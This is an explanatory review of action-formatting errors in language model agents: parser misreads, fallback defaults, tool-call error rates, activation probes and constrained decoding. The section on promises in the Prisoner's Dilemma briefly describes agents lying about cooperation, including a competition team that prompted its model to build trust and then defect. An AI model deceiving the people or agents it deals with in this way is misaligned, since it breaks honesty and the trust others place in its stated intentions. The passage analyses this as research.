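# Action-formatting errors in language model agents and their effects in multi-agent interaction

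## How does a language model's text become an action, and where can it go wrong?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A language model agent connects the model to ordinary software that reads the text and acts on it, for example by running a command, clicking a button, placing a bet or submitting an offer. An action-formatting error occurs when the model chooses one action but the software carries out another, or none. These errors matter most when several agents interact, because the other agents respond to what the software did and cannot see what the model chose.

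Researchers who test agents in games and negotiations usually want to learn whether a model reasons well, cooperates or keeps its promises. They can mistake a formatting error for poor reasoning, a failure to cooperate or a broken promise.

### The agent loop

The software around a language model, called the harness, shows the model the situation, reads its output and carries out the action. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this process in the company's coding agent. The harness adds the user's input to the prompt, the written instructions for the model, and runs the model. If the reply calls for an action, the harness performs it, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again.

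In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built such a loop for repairing software. At each step the model wrote a thought and a command, and the next prompt included the command's output. With the same model, the agent solved 18% of a 300-problem test set using their purpose-built interface and 11% using an ordinary command line. This gain shows that an agent's score depends on both the model and the harness. It doesn't measure the effect of formatting errors, because the new interface changed much besides the format of commands.

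When several agents play a game, they interact through a simulator. In *MINDGAMES* (2026), which reports on a competition among 944 submitted agents, the simulator keeps the true state of the game, sends each player a text observation, receives a text action in return and updates the state.

### A game with two options

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for every combination of actions. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small language models play it with these payoffs (the row player's points come first):

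| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Plays A (cooperate) | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Plays B (defect) | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player always scores more by choosing B (defecting) than A (cooperating), getting 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 1 point each, whereas they would get 3 each if both cooperated. In repeated play, each player sees the earlier rounds, so defecting now can lead to retaliation later. Steady cooperation also gives the two players a combined 6 points per round, compared with 5 if they take turns exploiting each other. Lorè and colleagues ran ten rounds and did not tell the agents how many there would be.

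Their prompt also forbade abstaining. In a negotiation, however, a party can walk away and receive its outside option, the value it gets without a deal. For example, a seller who already holds a firm bid of 80 for a car has an outside option of 80 and gains nothing from a deal at 75.

### One decision, followed through

Suppose the harness requires the answer in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a text format that stores data as named fields between braces. The schema, which specifies the form an action must take, has one field, `action`, whose value must be `"A"` or `"B"`. Lorè and colleagues asked for only a letter, but the fuller layout below follows *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), in which poker agents reasoned, wrote a line beginning with DECISION, and then gave their action in JSON.

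1. The harness sends the prompt: the rules, the payoffs and the history, in which both players have chosen A so far.
2. The model writes its reasoning. Defecting would gain two points now and probably cost more later.
3. It writes its stated conclusion: `DECISION: A`.
4. It writes the action: `{"action": "A"}`.
5. The parser, the part of the harness that turns text into one of the allowed actions, finds the JSON object, reads the field and checks the value.
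6. The harness enters A as the executed action, waits for the other player's move and awards the points.
7. The next prompt to each agent reports both actions and both payoffs.

The other agent's prompt contains nothing from steps 2 to 5. If step 5 goes wrong, that prompt states the wrong action as fact. The first agent's own history also lists the wrong action, as a move it never chose.

### Where the action gets lost

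The model may write no action at all. For example, it may decide to cooperate, write "I will cooperate this round", and stop without issuing an action. Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026) found this error in agents that process invoices, as they report in *When Agents Fail to Act*. When asked to query a database, a model wrote a fluent sentence stating the payment amount but never issued the query. Such omissions made up about two thirds of the 200 failures they inspected by hand.

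The model can also write an action with broken syntax, such as `{"action": "A"` without the closing brace. Some faults of this kind are trivial to a human reader. *EMHO* (2026), a study of harnesses for embodied agents, lists common ones, including code fences around an otherwise correct JSON object and friendly prose before or after it.

A model can also write valid JSON with a wrong field, such as `{"move": "A"}` in our game. The coordination games in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) have separate message and action stages, each with its own schema, and some models occasionally returned a message object in the action stage. Huang and colleagues saw the same kind of error in tool names, where a model called `database_query` instead of `db_query_tool`.

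A move can also be readable but illegal, such as `{"action": "C"}` in a game that has no option C. *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark built on a cooperative bomb-defusal video game, classifies these errors separately from malformed output. Its examples are a click on a label that isn't on the screen and coordinates beyond the screen's edge. An action can also be legal at some points in a game and not at others, such as a raise in poker.

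In all four cases the harness can detect that something is wrong. In the remaining one it can't, because the parser accepts the output but extracts the wrong action. The parser of Lorè and colleagues accepts a lone letter and otherwise takes the first standalone A or B in the reply, so it would read "Choosing A would be naive, so B" as A. The poker simulator in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) falls back on the first JSON object in a reply. This works well when there is only one, but if a model first wrote out an option it meant to reject, the simulator would play that option.

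These two examples are constructed from the published rules, but *WebFovea* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, reports real cases. Its model sometimes wrote the rest of the episode in a single reply, inventing the website's responses, and once submitted a final answer at the first step without having seen the data. In another run, the model added a stray formatting marker to its output, and the harness typed the marker into a search box along with the intended words. In its reasoning, the model eventually identified the problem, but it kept producing the marker until it had used up its 40 steps.

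### Rejected, misread, or simply a bad decision

A rejected action is output that the harness flags as unreadable or not allowed, while a misread action is output that the harness accepts as valid but carries out as something else. Rejected actions leave a record, but misread actions usually do not. When Lorè and colleagues audited their games for errors, they could count the tiny share of replies in which the parser found no letter, but a reply in which it found the wrong letter would look like any other move.

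A stricter parser rejects more outputs but misreads fewer. The engine in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* never guesses an action from keywords, so it rejects outputs that a more forgiving parser would interpret, sometimes correctly and sometimes not.

The harness's fallback rule, which sets how it responds to a rejected action, determines what the other agents learn about the rejection. In the *MINDGAMES* competition's version of the word game Codenames, the other players read a notice that a teammate or rival had given no valid guess. In the competition's three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the harness replaced an invalid decision with "cooperate" and counted that as the player's move.

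Bad reasoning is different from an action-formatting error. One of Wang's poker agents put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the break-even chance at 0.167, and correctly restated its rule, which was to raise whenever the first number exceeds the second by more than 0.05. It then announced a call, citing the "marginal strength" of its hand. The decision contradicted the agent's own rule, but the harness executed it correctly. Deliberate defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma isn't a formatting error either, because the model concludes B, writes B, and the harness plays B.

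Published lists of agent errors often mix errors in converting text into an action with errors in deciding what to do. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review, reproduces a list of seven types of tool-use error, including invalid output format, invented function names, repeated calls and incorrect argument values. The first two are conversion errors, while a repeated call is normally poor planning. An incorrect value might be either, because the model could have chosen the wrong number or miswritten the right one. Omitted calls are also ambiguous. Huang and colleagues attribute them to weak procedural reasoning, meaning that the model failed to see that the task required a call. If so, the model intended no action, and the omission falls outside the definition used here. But a response that says "I will cooperate this round" without any JSON falls within the definition, because the text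 states the decision.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) make a comparable distinction for people in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*. Their model allows for mistaken goals (a builder who means to spell "pear" in blocks aims for "paer"), mistaken plans (a player uses up a key needed later) and mistaken actions (a builder accidentally drops a block in the wrong place). Action-formatting errors correspond to mistaken actions.

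### An agent that promises A and plays B

The boundary is hardest to draw when an agent's action contradicts its promise. In one version of the experiment by Lorè and colleagues, each agent sent its partner a short message before acting. If the message promises cooperation but the executed action is B, at least four different sequences of events could explain the mismatch.

The promise may have been a lie. The prompt allowed agents to act against their stated intentions, and one team in the *MINDGAMES* competition prompted its model to build trust through early cooperation and then defect. The agent may also have changed its mind after reading its partner's message, which it saw only after writing its promise. In both cases the agent intended B and there is no error. But the model may have decided on A and written B, or written A in a sentence from which the parser extracted B. The reply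 may also have contained neither letter. This harness then enters B by default and ends that pair's game, and the main analysis leaves the pair out.

The message to the partner is poor evidence of what the agent intends. A stated conclusion is better evidence because it comes later and the agent isn't writing it to persuade anyone. If the message promised A, `DECISION: B` followed by B suggests a choice, whether a lie or a change of mind. `DECISION: A` followed by `{"action": "B"}` suggests an action-formatting error, though a last-moment reversal remains possible. If both lines have A and the game log has B, the harness caused the error. Lorè and colleagues told their agents not to discuss the choice in the action phase, which removes the one line that would distinguish a formatting error from a betrayal.

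### The conversion matrix

The conversion matrix is a table that gives the probability of each executed action for each intended action. Each row covers one intended action and adds up to 1. With a perfect model and harness, the diagonal entries would be 1 and all others would be 0.

The simplest model of execution errors uses a single number, the execution noise ε, which is the probability that the executed action differs from the intended one. Alanqary and colleagues model slips by having the agent perform, with probability ε, one of the other available actions at random. With two available actions, the agent performs the intended one with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε.

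Harnesses need not be so even-handed. Let *r* be the probability that the output is unreadable, and *m* the probability that the parser takes a readable output for the opposite action, and suppose that neither depends on the intention. If the harness substitutes B for unreadable output, an intended A turns into B with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*m*, while an intended B turns into A with probability (1 − *r*)*m* only. With *r* at 4% and *m* at 1%, figures picked for illustration, the matrix for each default is:

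| Default | Intended | Executed A | Executed B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 95.04% | 4.96% |
| B | B | 0.96% | 99.04% |
| A | A | 99.04% | 0.96% |
| A | B | 4.96% | 95.04% |

For an agent that always intends to cooperate, ε is about five times higher under the first default than under the second, even though the model's output is identical. The harness used by Lorè and colleagues defaults to B, while *MINDGAMES* defaults to cooperation. A harness that discards the round instead needs a third column for "no action", which would contain 4% in each row here.

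A game score therefore measures the model and its harness together. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a study of how well models anticipate opponents, reports a run in which the harness replaced one incomplete answer with a random move. It describes the result as the payoff of the deployed system, not of the model's correctly parsed actions alone.

### Why intention has to be inferred

The rows of the matrix, which represent intended actions, are harder to fill in. Executed actions are in the log, but intended actions can't be looked up anywhere. "Intended" is shorthand here for whatever action the model's computation had arrived at.

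The reasoning text is one source of evidence about what an agent concluded, but it is easy to misread. Wang tried to recover his agents' conclusions by searching for phrases such as "should raise". The agents often mentioned several possible actions ("I could call here, but raising is stronger"), and the phrase parser often picked the wrong one. As a result, it found far more mismatches between conclusion and action than a comparison using the DECISION line did. A researcher's measuring tool can therefore misread an agent's text in the same way a harness can.

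Token probabilities are another source of evidence. Lorè and colleagues recorded the probability that a model gave to A and to B as the next token, then rescaled the two to sum to 1. This isolates the preference between the valid actions, but it removes the probability of writing something unreadable, so it cannot show a formatting error. Their models also picked each token partly at random, so a model that gave A a probability of 0.9 could still produce B. Where no stated conclusion came first, it seems safer to count B as the model's choice than as a mistake, since a player who mixes two actions at random is following a strategy even when the less likely action comes up.

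The other agents have less to go on than the researcher. They must reason backwards from behaviour, as people do. Alanqary and colleagues showed volunteers animations of agents that blundered on the way to a goal, and the volunteers could often name the goal regardless; a model that allowed for faulty plans and slips matched their judgements better overall than one with action noise alone. For the two-option game Bayes' rule gives the calculation. Suppose a player believes that its partner intends A with probability 0.9, and then sees B. Under the harness that defaults to B, the probability that the partner nevertheless intended A is

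(0.9 × 0.0496) / (0.9 × 0.0496 + 0.1 × 0.9904) ≈ 0.31.

If the harness defaults to A, the probability that an observed defection is an accident is about 0.08. It is nearly four times as high under the other harness, and a player who does not know the fallback rule cannot tell which probability applies.

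## Why do models produce malformed actions, and how often?

The 4% chance of unreadable output in the example matrices was arbitrary. Measured rates range from almost zero to more than half of attempts, depending on the model, the tools and what the researchers count as an error.

Nearly all of these measurements concern tool calls, not game moves. A tool is a function that the harness runs at the model's request, such as a database query, and a tool call is the text that names the function and supplies its arguments. An agent can also submit a game move as a tool call, so the same errors can occur in games.

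### How a call goes wrong

A single wrong token can make a call unreadable, so an offer with six fields is riskier than a one-letter move. Suppose that each token has a 0.05% chance of breaking the format, independently of the others. A 60-token call then fails with probability 1 − 0.9995⁶⁰, or about 3%, while a five-token answer fails about 0.25% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, though, because a model that has the schema wrong will repeat the mistake.

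Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) break down errors by type in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*. They tested 18 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 750 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calls. An automatic checker sorted each response into one of seven outcomes. The table gives the percentage of tasks with each outcome for seven of the models, where 8B means 8 billion parameters.

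| Model | Correct | Unparseable | Wrong type | Missing argument | Invented name | Needless call | Wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 13.7 | 52.1 | 1.9 | 22.0 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.1 | 1.6 | 37.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.8 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 85.6 | 7.1 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Granite 20B Code | 57.6 | 31.7 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
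| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 4.8 |
| watt-tool 70B | 91.2 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.1 |

**Prose instead of a call.** A model may answer in ordinary sentences where the harness needs a call, as in the invoice example. The checker's list has no category for this error, so such a reply presumably counts as unparseable. The prose can also imitate the result of a call. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) ran GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B on 750 questions that required a tool, and neither model produced a valid call. Several of their answers nevertheless cited a tool by name and gave plausible-looking values. Soni suspects that the parser may have missed some of Mistral's calls.

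**Invented names.** The prompt lists each tool's name and arguments, and the model has to reproduce them exactly. Inventing a name is fairly rare. Gemma 3 1B did so on 6% of the leaderboard tasks, and none of the other 17 models exceeded about 2%.

**Missing fields.** A schema usually marks some arguments as required, and a model may leave one out. Gemma 3 1B did this on 22% of tasks, and every other model did it on less than 2%. These tasks were short and had clear schemas, but the error is much more common in long puzzles with unfamiliar tools.

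Models sometimes give a value the wrong type. For example, if a schema asks for a number and the model puts the digits in quotation marks, the value is parsed as text. Type errors invalidated 37% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses but 4% of those from Qwen3 8B, a model of the same size.

**Unfamiliar schemas.** A model that can follow a format can still apply it badly to kinds of tools it has rarely seen. Based on accuracy figures from Yeats and colleagues, Qwen3 8B made 25 errors on the leaderboard's 600 tasks with Python functions and 59 on its 150 tasks with Java or JavaScript functions. More practice with Python during training could plausibly explain the difference, but the study didn't test this.

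**Truncation.** Each request to a model limits how many tokens it may write. If the reasoning reaches that limit, the call is cut off partway or never starts. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) allowed 16,384 tokens to prevent this, whereas Soni allowed 1,024. The risk is greater when a model gets stuck repeating itself. In Soni's tests, the reasoning model QwQ-32B did so in 34 of 1,000 runs when it always took the most probable token, and in 22 when it picked tokens partly at random. The leaderboard's checker doesn't count truncated calls separately, so they would be counted as unparseable.

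Step limits can also cut an agent off. In Huang and colleagues' invoice system, the 7B version of Qwen2.5 often looped and occasionally exceeded the harness's 25-step limit, at which point the harness ended the run.

### Omitted calls and malformed calls

Many error counts combine omitted calls with malformed ones. The invoice study is useful here because it included a manual review of a sample of the failures.

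Huang and colleagues' system had three agents. An email agent read incoming documents, using a text-recognition tool when an invoice was an image. A data agent queried and updated a database, and a reconciliation agent coordinated the work and made the final decision. They ran the system on 1,980 synthetic tasks with each of 14 models. They compressed the open-weight models to about 4 bits per parameter to fit them on a workstation or laptop, and this compression may have reduced accuracy somewhat.

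Among the Qwen2.5 models, the success rate rose with size from 13.9% at 3B to 57.3% at 7B, 96.6% at 14B and 100% at 32B, then fell slightly to 95.1% at 72B. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also completed every task, while GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in that family, completed 85.7%.

The paper classifies failures by tool and by type: a tool "not initialized", wrong arguments, an error while the tool ran, or a bad result. For the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5, about 97% of failures were labeled "not initialized". The paper defines that label as a malformed call, a wrong tool name or an invalid parameter structure. But about two thirds of the 200 failures with this label that were inspected by hand were omissions. Those 200 came from Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Functionary-Small (an 8B model built for calling functions).

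Qwen2.5 3B and Functionary-Small both failed to initialize a tool on roughly 85% of tasks, but omissions made up about 89% of the sampled failures from Qwen2.5 3B and about 55% of those from Functionary-Small. If these proportions hold for all the failures, Qwen2.5 3B wrote a malformed call on about 9% of tasks and Functionary-Small on about 38%. These are rough estimates from a small sample.

The hand inspection didn't cover the stronger models, which failed few tasks and in different ways. GPT-4o failed 23 tasks, 22 of them because it didn't initialize a tool. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 44, and in 39 of those it called a tool with the wrong arguments.

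Soni's "Tool-Skip" category covers any response without a valid executed call, so it combines omitted and malformed calls. On the 750 questions that required a tool, the rates were 11.8% for Grok 4.3, 14.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 15.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 28.5% for Qwen2.5 7B. Some models may have decided to answer from memory, and others may have judged a tool necessary and then failed to call it, so these figures are not rates of formatting error.

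The results for Llama 3.1 8B hint that some skips were failed attempts to call a tool. The model called tools on 98% of Soni's control questions, which needed none, yet it had a Tool-Skip rate of 21% on the questions that did need one. It seems unlikely that a model that calls tools so often when they aren't needed would make no attempt to call one on 21% of the questions that need it. Malformed calls would explain the pattern, although the published rates can't confirm this.

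Soni's other categories are not action-formatting errors. A model that ignored a tool's result, or added invented details to it, had already made a valid call. The test could show whether a model had used the result because its fake tools returned values that contradicted what the model was likely to remember. Calling a tool for a question that needs none is a poor decision, but the harness carries out the call correctly.

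An omitted call is not always a failure. *TOOLMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave models competition mathematics problems along with tools that could perform the steps. With exactly the right tools available, GPT-5 called one on only 3.9% of problems and still answered 99.2% correctly. Llama 3 8B called tools on 90.7% of problems and answered 23.7% of those correctly. GPT-5 could do the mathematics unaided, but an agent has to act to query a private database or submit a bid.

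Choi and colleagues classified failed runs using nine labels that come closer to separating a model's decisions from how it writes them as calls. There are separate labels for choosing an unsuitable tool, naming a tool that doesn't exist and supplying a wrong value of the right type. A "formatting error" is a call that violates the schema, contains broken JSON or appears as plain text. A run can have several labels, so one in which the model picks the wrong tool and also leaves out an argument counts under both.

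Even these labels miss some errors, because the researchers applied them only to failed runs, 100 from each of three models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B). Their harness returned an error message after a malformed call and let the model continue. A model could therefore break the format, correct itself and solve the problem, and the sample would not include that error.

### Why one model's error rate doesn't carry over to another task

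GPT-5 is the clearest example. *AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on escape-room puzzles in which they must work out what unfamiliar tools do and feed the output of one into the next. Difficulty is the number of linked tools and items, from 5 to 25. It classifies by type every failed tool call that 11 models made on 240 puzzles.

GPT-5 averaged 0.5 structurally malformed calls per puzzle at the easiest level and 2.0 at difficulty 20, including calls that didn't identify the tool. For each of the other ten models, the average rounded to 0.0 at all four levels. Dividing GPT-5's errors by its average number of calls gives a rate between 1% and 2%. That may be an underestimate, because the call totals appear to include simple inspections of objects, which the error analysis left out.

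GPT-5 also left out required arguments, averaging 3.1 omissions per puzzle at the easiest level and 10.9 at difficulty 20. MiniMax-M2 made almost no such errors on easy puzzles but averaged 13.4 at difficulty 20, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 never averaged more than 0.3. The two DeepSeek models had a different weakness and, nearly once per puzzle at difficulty 20, tried to operate an object in a way its type didn't allow.

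Some of the missing arguments may be deliberate rather than conversion errors. An agent that hasn't yet found a value might submit a partial call because the environment reports which arguments are right. This explanation is less plausible for the malformed calls. Guo and colleagues interpret them as a failure to follow the format of unfamiliar tools, though a poor fit between GPT-5 and this harness could produce the same pattern.

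In the travel-planning tasks of Qian and colleagues, only 0.01% of GPT-5's tool use was invalid, which includes using wrong tool names or parameter names. The rate was 5.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 21.3% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 32.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. It was 20.0% for GPT-4o, even though that model had completed nearly 99% of the invoice tasks. Qwen3 8B, which is far smaller than DeepSeek-V3.1, had a rate of 0.7%.

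The benchmarks define errors differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. The models also rank differently across benchmarks. GPT-5 was the only model with frequent format errors in one test but was nearly flawless in another, and definitions alone are unlikely to explain that difference. An error rate measured on invoices or escape rooms is weak evidence of how often the same model will submit a malformed bid in an auction, so researchers running a game need to count the errors in their own harness.

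Task success is a poor substitute for that count. GPT-4o completed 90% of the travel tasks even though a fifth of its tool use was invalid, presumably because it could try again. In a game that allows one attempt per turn, it could not retry an invalid action within the same turn.

The most recent models in these studies produced few malformed actions. In the escape rooms, the average number of format errors rounded to zero for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. At difficulty 20, these models omitted required arguments between 0.3 and 1.1 times per puzzle. GPT-5.4 had the highest count, which was about 0.5% of its calls. These figures may not apply to models released since. The hand-inspected failures and the detailed breakdown of error types come only from smaller or older models, so there is much less evidence on how frontier models fail than on how often they do.

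Small error rates still add up over repeated play. If each of two players has a 0.5% chance of producing a malformed action in every round, a ten-round game has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰) of containing at least one. At 2% per action, the chance is about 33%.

### Detecting errors from a model's internal activations

A schema check catches a missing field but accepts a valid call with the wrong value. Yeats and colleagues tested whether a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes a token, could reveal both kinds of error. They recorded these activations at the last token of each call, at every fifth layer, and trained a simple classifier called a linear probe to tell correct calls from incorrect ones.

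The probe takes the list of activations **z**, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

P(call is wrong) = σ(**w** · **z** + *b*)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer of each model on 70% of the calls and tested it on the other 30%. They excluded models that got around 20% or more of the tasks wrong, in order to study models that were already fairly reliable.

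AUROC measures the probe's accuracy as the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong call a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Most models exceeded 0.80 at most layers, and the 70B models averaged about 0.06 higher than those around 8B. Middle and late layers worked best, though the last layer was often a little worse.

Probes also detected types of error that were missing from their training data. In one test, probes trained on wrong values, missing arguments and unparseable calls had to detect needless calls, invented names and wrong types. Scores for many models still exceeded 0.75, both in this test and when the training and test error types were swapped. The paper concludes that the probes detect something general about incorrect calls rather than the surface features of one error type.

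An AUROC above 0.80 can still mean many false alarms. When set to catch 90% of wrong calls, probes on the 70B models also flagged about 34% of correct ones, and probes on the 8B models flagged 50% to 60%. If an agent on a 70B model made 1,000 calls, 100 of them wrong, the probe would catch 90 of the wrong calls and flag about 306 of the 900 correct ones, so roughly three in four alarms would be false. That may be tolerable if an alarm only triggers a quick second check, but not if it forfeits the agent's turn.

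The test sets were small, with 225 calls each (30 per cent of 750), of which only about 20 to 37 were wrong at the error rates of the models included. The tasks were also short and clearly specified, unlike a long negotiation. A probe needs access to activations, which developers of closed models don't normally share with outside researchers.

Probes worked better on Llama 3.1 8B (AUROC 0.90 to 0.95) than on Hermes 3, a version of the same base model tuned for tool use (0.72 to 0.83). The paper presents this as support for a wider pattern of probes being less effective on models tuned for tool use. However, nearly four fifths of Llama's errors were type errors, while Hermes's errors were more varied, so the Llama probe may have had an easier task.

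The probes also learned to predict whether a call matched the benchmark's answer key, not whether it matched the model's intention. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no answer key, since either A or B could be the intended move. To detect an action-formatting error there, researchers would have to train a probe on examples where they already knew which move the model intended.

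## Does forcing the output into a valid format fix the problem?

Constrained decoding can eliminate nearly all unreadable output. At each step, it blocks every token that would break the required format, so the model can only write valid text. But the valid text may contain an action that wasn't the model's most probable choice. Researchers disagree about whether structured formats also make models reason worse.

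### How constrained decoding works

Before the model picks each token, constrained decoding changes the probabilities of the candidates.

1. The developer supplies a grammar, a set of rules that defines every acceptable output. In our game it permits only `{"action": "A"}` and `{"action": "B"}`.
2. The decoder compares the text so far with the grammar and works out which tokens could come next.
3. It masks all other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero.
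4. It renormalises the remaining probabilities, dividing each by their total so that they again add up to 1.
5. It picks a token, adds it to the text and returns to step 2 until the output is complete.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write steps 3 and 4 as an equation. If *P*(*s*) is the model's own probability for a permitted token *s*, and *Z* is the total probability of all permitted tokens, the new probability is

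P_C(*s*) = *P*(*s*) / *Z*

Suppose a model has decided to cooperate but tends to write the word instead of the letter. After `{"action": "`, it might have these probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

| Next token | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| `Co` (start of "Cooperate") | 70% | 0% |
| `B` | 12% | 60% |
| `A` | 8% | 40% |
| `De` (start of "Defect") | 6% | 0% |
| Anything else | 4% | 0% |

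Here *Z* is 0.20, so B's share is 0.12 / 0.20, or 60%. Without the mask, a strict harness would reject 80% of the outputs. With it, the harness rejects none but plays B 60% of the time, even though the model gave 78% of its probability to cooperating, as either "Cooperate" or A. The mask checks only spelling, so the 70% for "Cooperate" does not pass to A. If the decoder always took the most probable allowed token, the agent would defect every time.

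The mask also checks only the next token. Suppose a poker agent may either "fold" or "raise 10". It starts with "raise" 60% of the time and "fold" 40%, but after "raise" it gives "20" a probability of 90% and "10" a probability of 10%. Without the mask, it would write "fold" 40% of the time and "raise 10" only 6%. The mask allows "raise" but then blocks "20", so the agent raises 10 in 60% of hands. Other methods, described in *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), try to preserve the model's relative probabilities for complete valid answers. In this example, the agent would then fold about 87% of the time (0.40 / 0.46). Computing those probabilities exactly is impractical, so these methods approximate them.

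In both examples, the distortion is large because the model gave little probability to valid text. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) derives this relationship formally. When *Z* is close to 1 at every step, the mask changes almost nothing.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON. The company dottxt, which develops constrained-decoding software, reported in a rebuttal that structured formats improved performance on the same datasets, and attributed the earlier result to prompts that weren't comparable.

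Lee and colleagues separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it with constrained decoding. They gave six open-weight models competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. The models answered under three conditions: freely; with a request for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX; and with the same request plus constrained decoding. Correct answers counted even if their format was broken, so the scores measure reasoning rather than format compliance.

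| Condition | Valid format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form answer | – | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Enforcement greatly improved compliance, although validity stayed below 100%, presumably because some responses reached their length limit before they were finished. Accuracy didn't rise. Requesting the format without enforcing it accounted for 4.2 points of the 5.8-point loss in accuracy. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and 36 of those already showed it when the format was only requested.

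Asking for JSON may make answers less accurate because it changes how much the model writes before answering. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of structured responses were shorter than the free-form response to the same question. Correct answers most often became wrong when the length changed a lot in either direction.

This kind of loss results from bad reasoning, not from an action-formatting error. The format can also influence choices that have no right answer. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models answered open requests such as "Name a tree" in prose or in a structured format. Structured answers were slightly more conventional on average. Only six of the 44 models showed a measurable shift when considered individually, all towards the most common answer. A similar shift in a coordination game could be mistaken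 for a strategic preference.

### Valid objects with wrong contents

Very small models show a sharper trade-off between validity and correctness. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 short problems each. One condition requested JSON in the prompt, and another enforced a schema with room only for the answer. Enforcing the schema raised the share of valid responses from 61.5% to 100% but cut correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of responses that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

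The loss nearly disappears if correct answers count only when they are also valid, because the share of responses that were both fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. On arithmetic problems, the models found the right answer 32.2% of the time when the prompt requested JSON, but only 3.3% of responses were both correct and valid. Enforcement raised that share to 5.3%. The models had probably been writing out their working in ways that broke the format, and the answer-only schema left no room for it.

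A second test avoids this problem. Qwen2.5 1.5B turned 200 requests for meetings into calendar entries, and every entry was valid both with only a prompt and with enforcement. However, 91.5% of entries were correct with only a prompt, compared with 48.0% with enforcement. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute entry, which calendar software would have accepted. Nearly all the other errors were also wrong durations.

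Masking alone doesn't easily explain this result. If the model already produced valid entries every time, a mask that blocked only invalid text should have removed almost nothing. The decoder may have imposed something narrower than the schema, such as a fixed field order or fixed spacing, but Ray didn't isolate the cause. The choice of decoding software evidently matters, since the accuracy of another model, SmolLM2, changed when Ray switched decoding programs. SmolLM2 was also an exception in the main test, where enforcement improved its accuracy.

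Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless prove that masking cannot make an answer less likely to be correct if the prompt and preceding reasoning stay fixed and the grammar permits the correct answer. Each masking step divides the correct answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so the probability cannot fall. In our example, the probability of A rises from 8% to 40%.

But the probability of B rises by the same factor, from 12% to 60%. The proof counts unreadable answers as failures, so converting them into a mixture of right and wrong answers can only help. This assumption is reasonable for an exam that penalizes a wrong answer no more than a blank. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an unintended defection can provoke retaliation, while a harness might let the model retry an unreadable move.

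Part of the disagreement therefore comes from how the researchers scored answers. Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers in broken formats and found a small further loss from masking. Nguyen and colleagues gave no credit for answers they couldn't extract, and found that enforcement generally helped when the prompt and expected format stayed the same. They got the most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, by adding content rules to the grammar, such as requiring exactly four letters on a task whose answers all had four. A game harness could do something similar by rebuilding the schema each turn to include only legal moves, though this wouldn't show which legal move the model intended.

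### Schema size and spare capacity

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that formatting competes with reasoning for a model's limited capacity, so a format does little harm when the task is easy for the model and much more when it is near the limit of the model's ability. Fan asked closed models to solve hard mathematics problems using schemas of different sizes. The light schema had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, while the heavy one required, among other things, a restatement of the problem, lists of values and checks on each step.

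| Model | Free reasoning | Light schema | Heavy schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 95.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 90.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 58.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0% | 58.3% | 36.3% |

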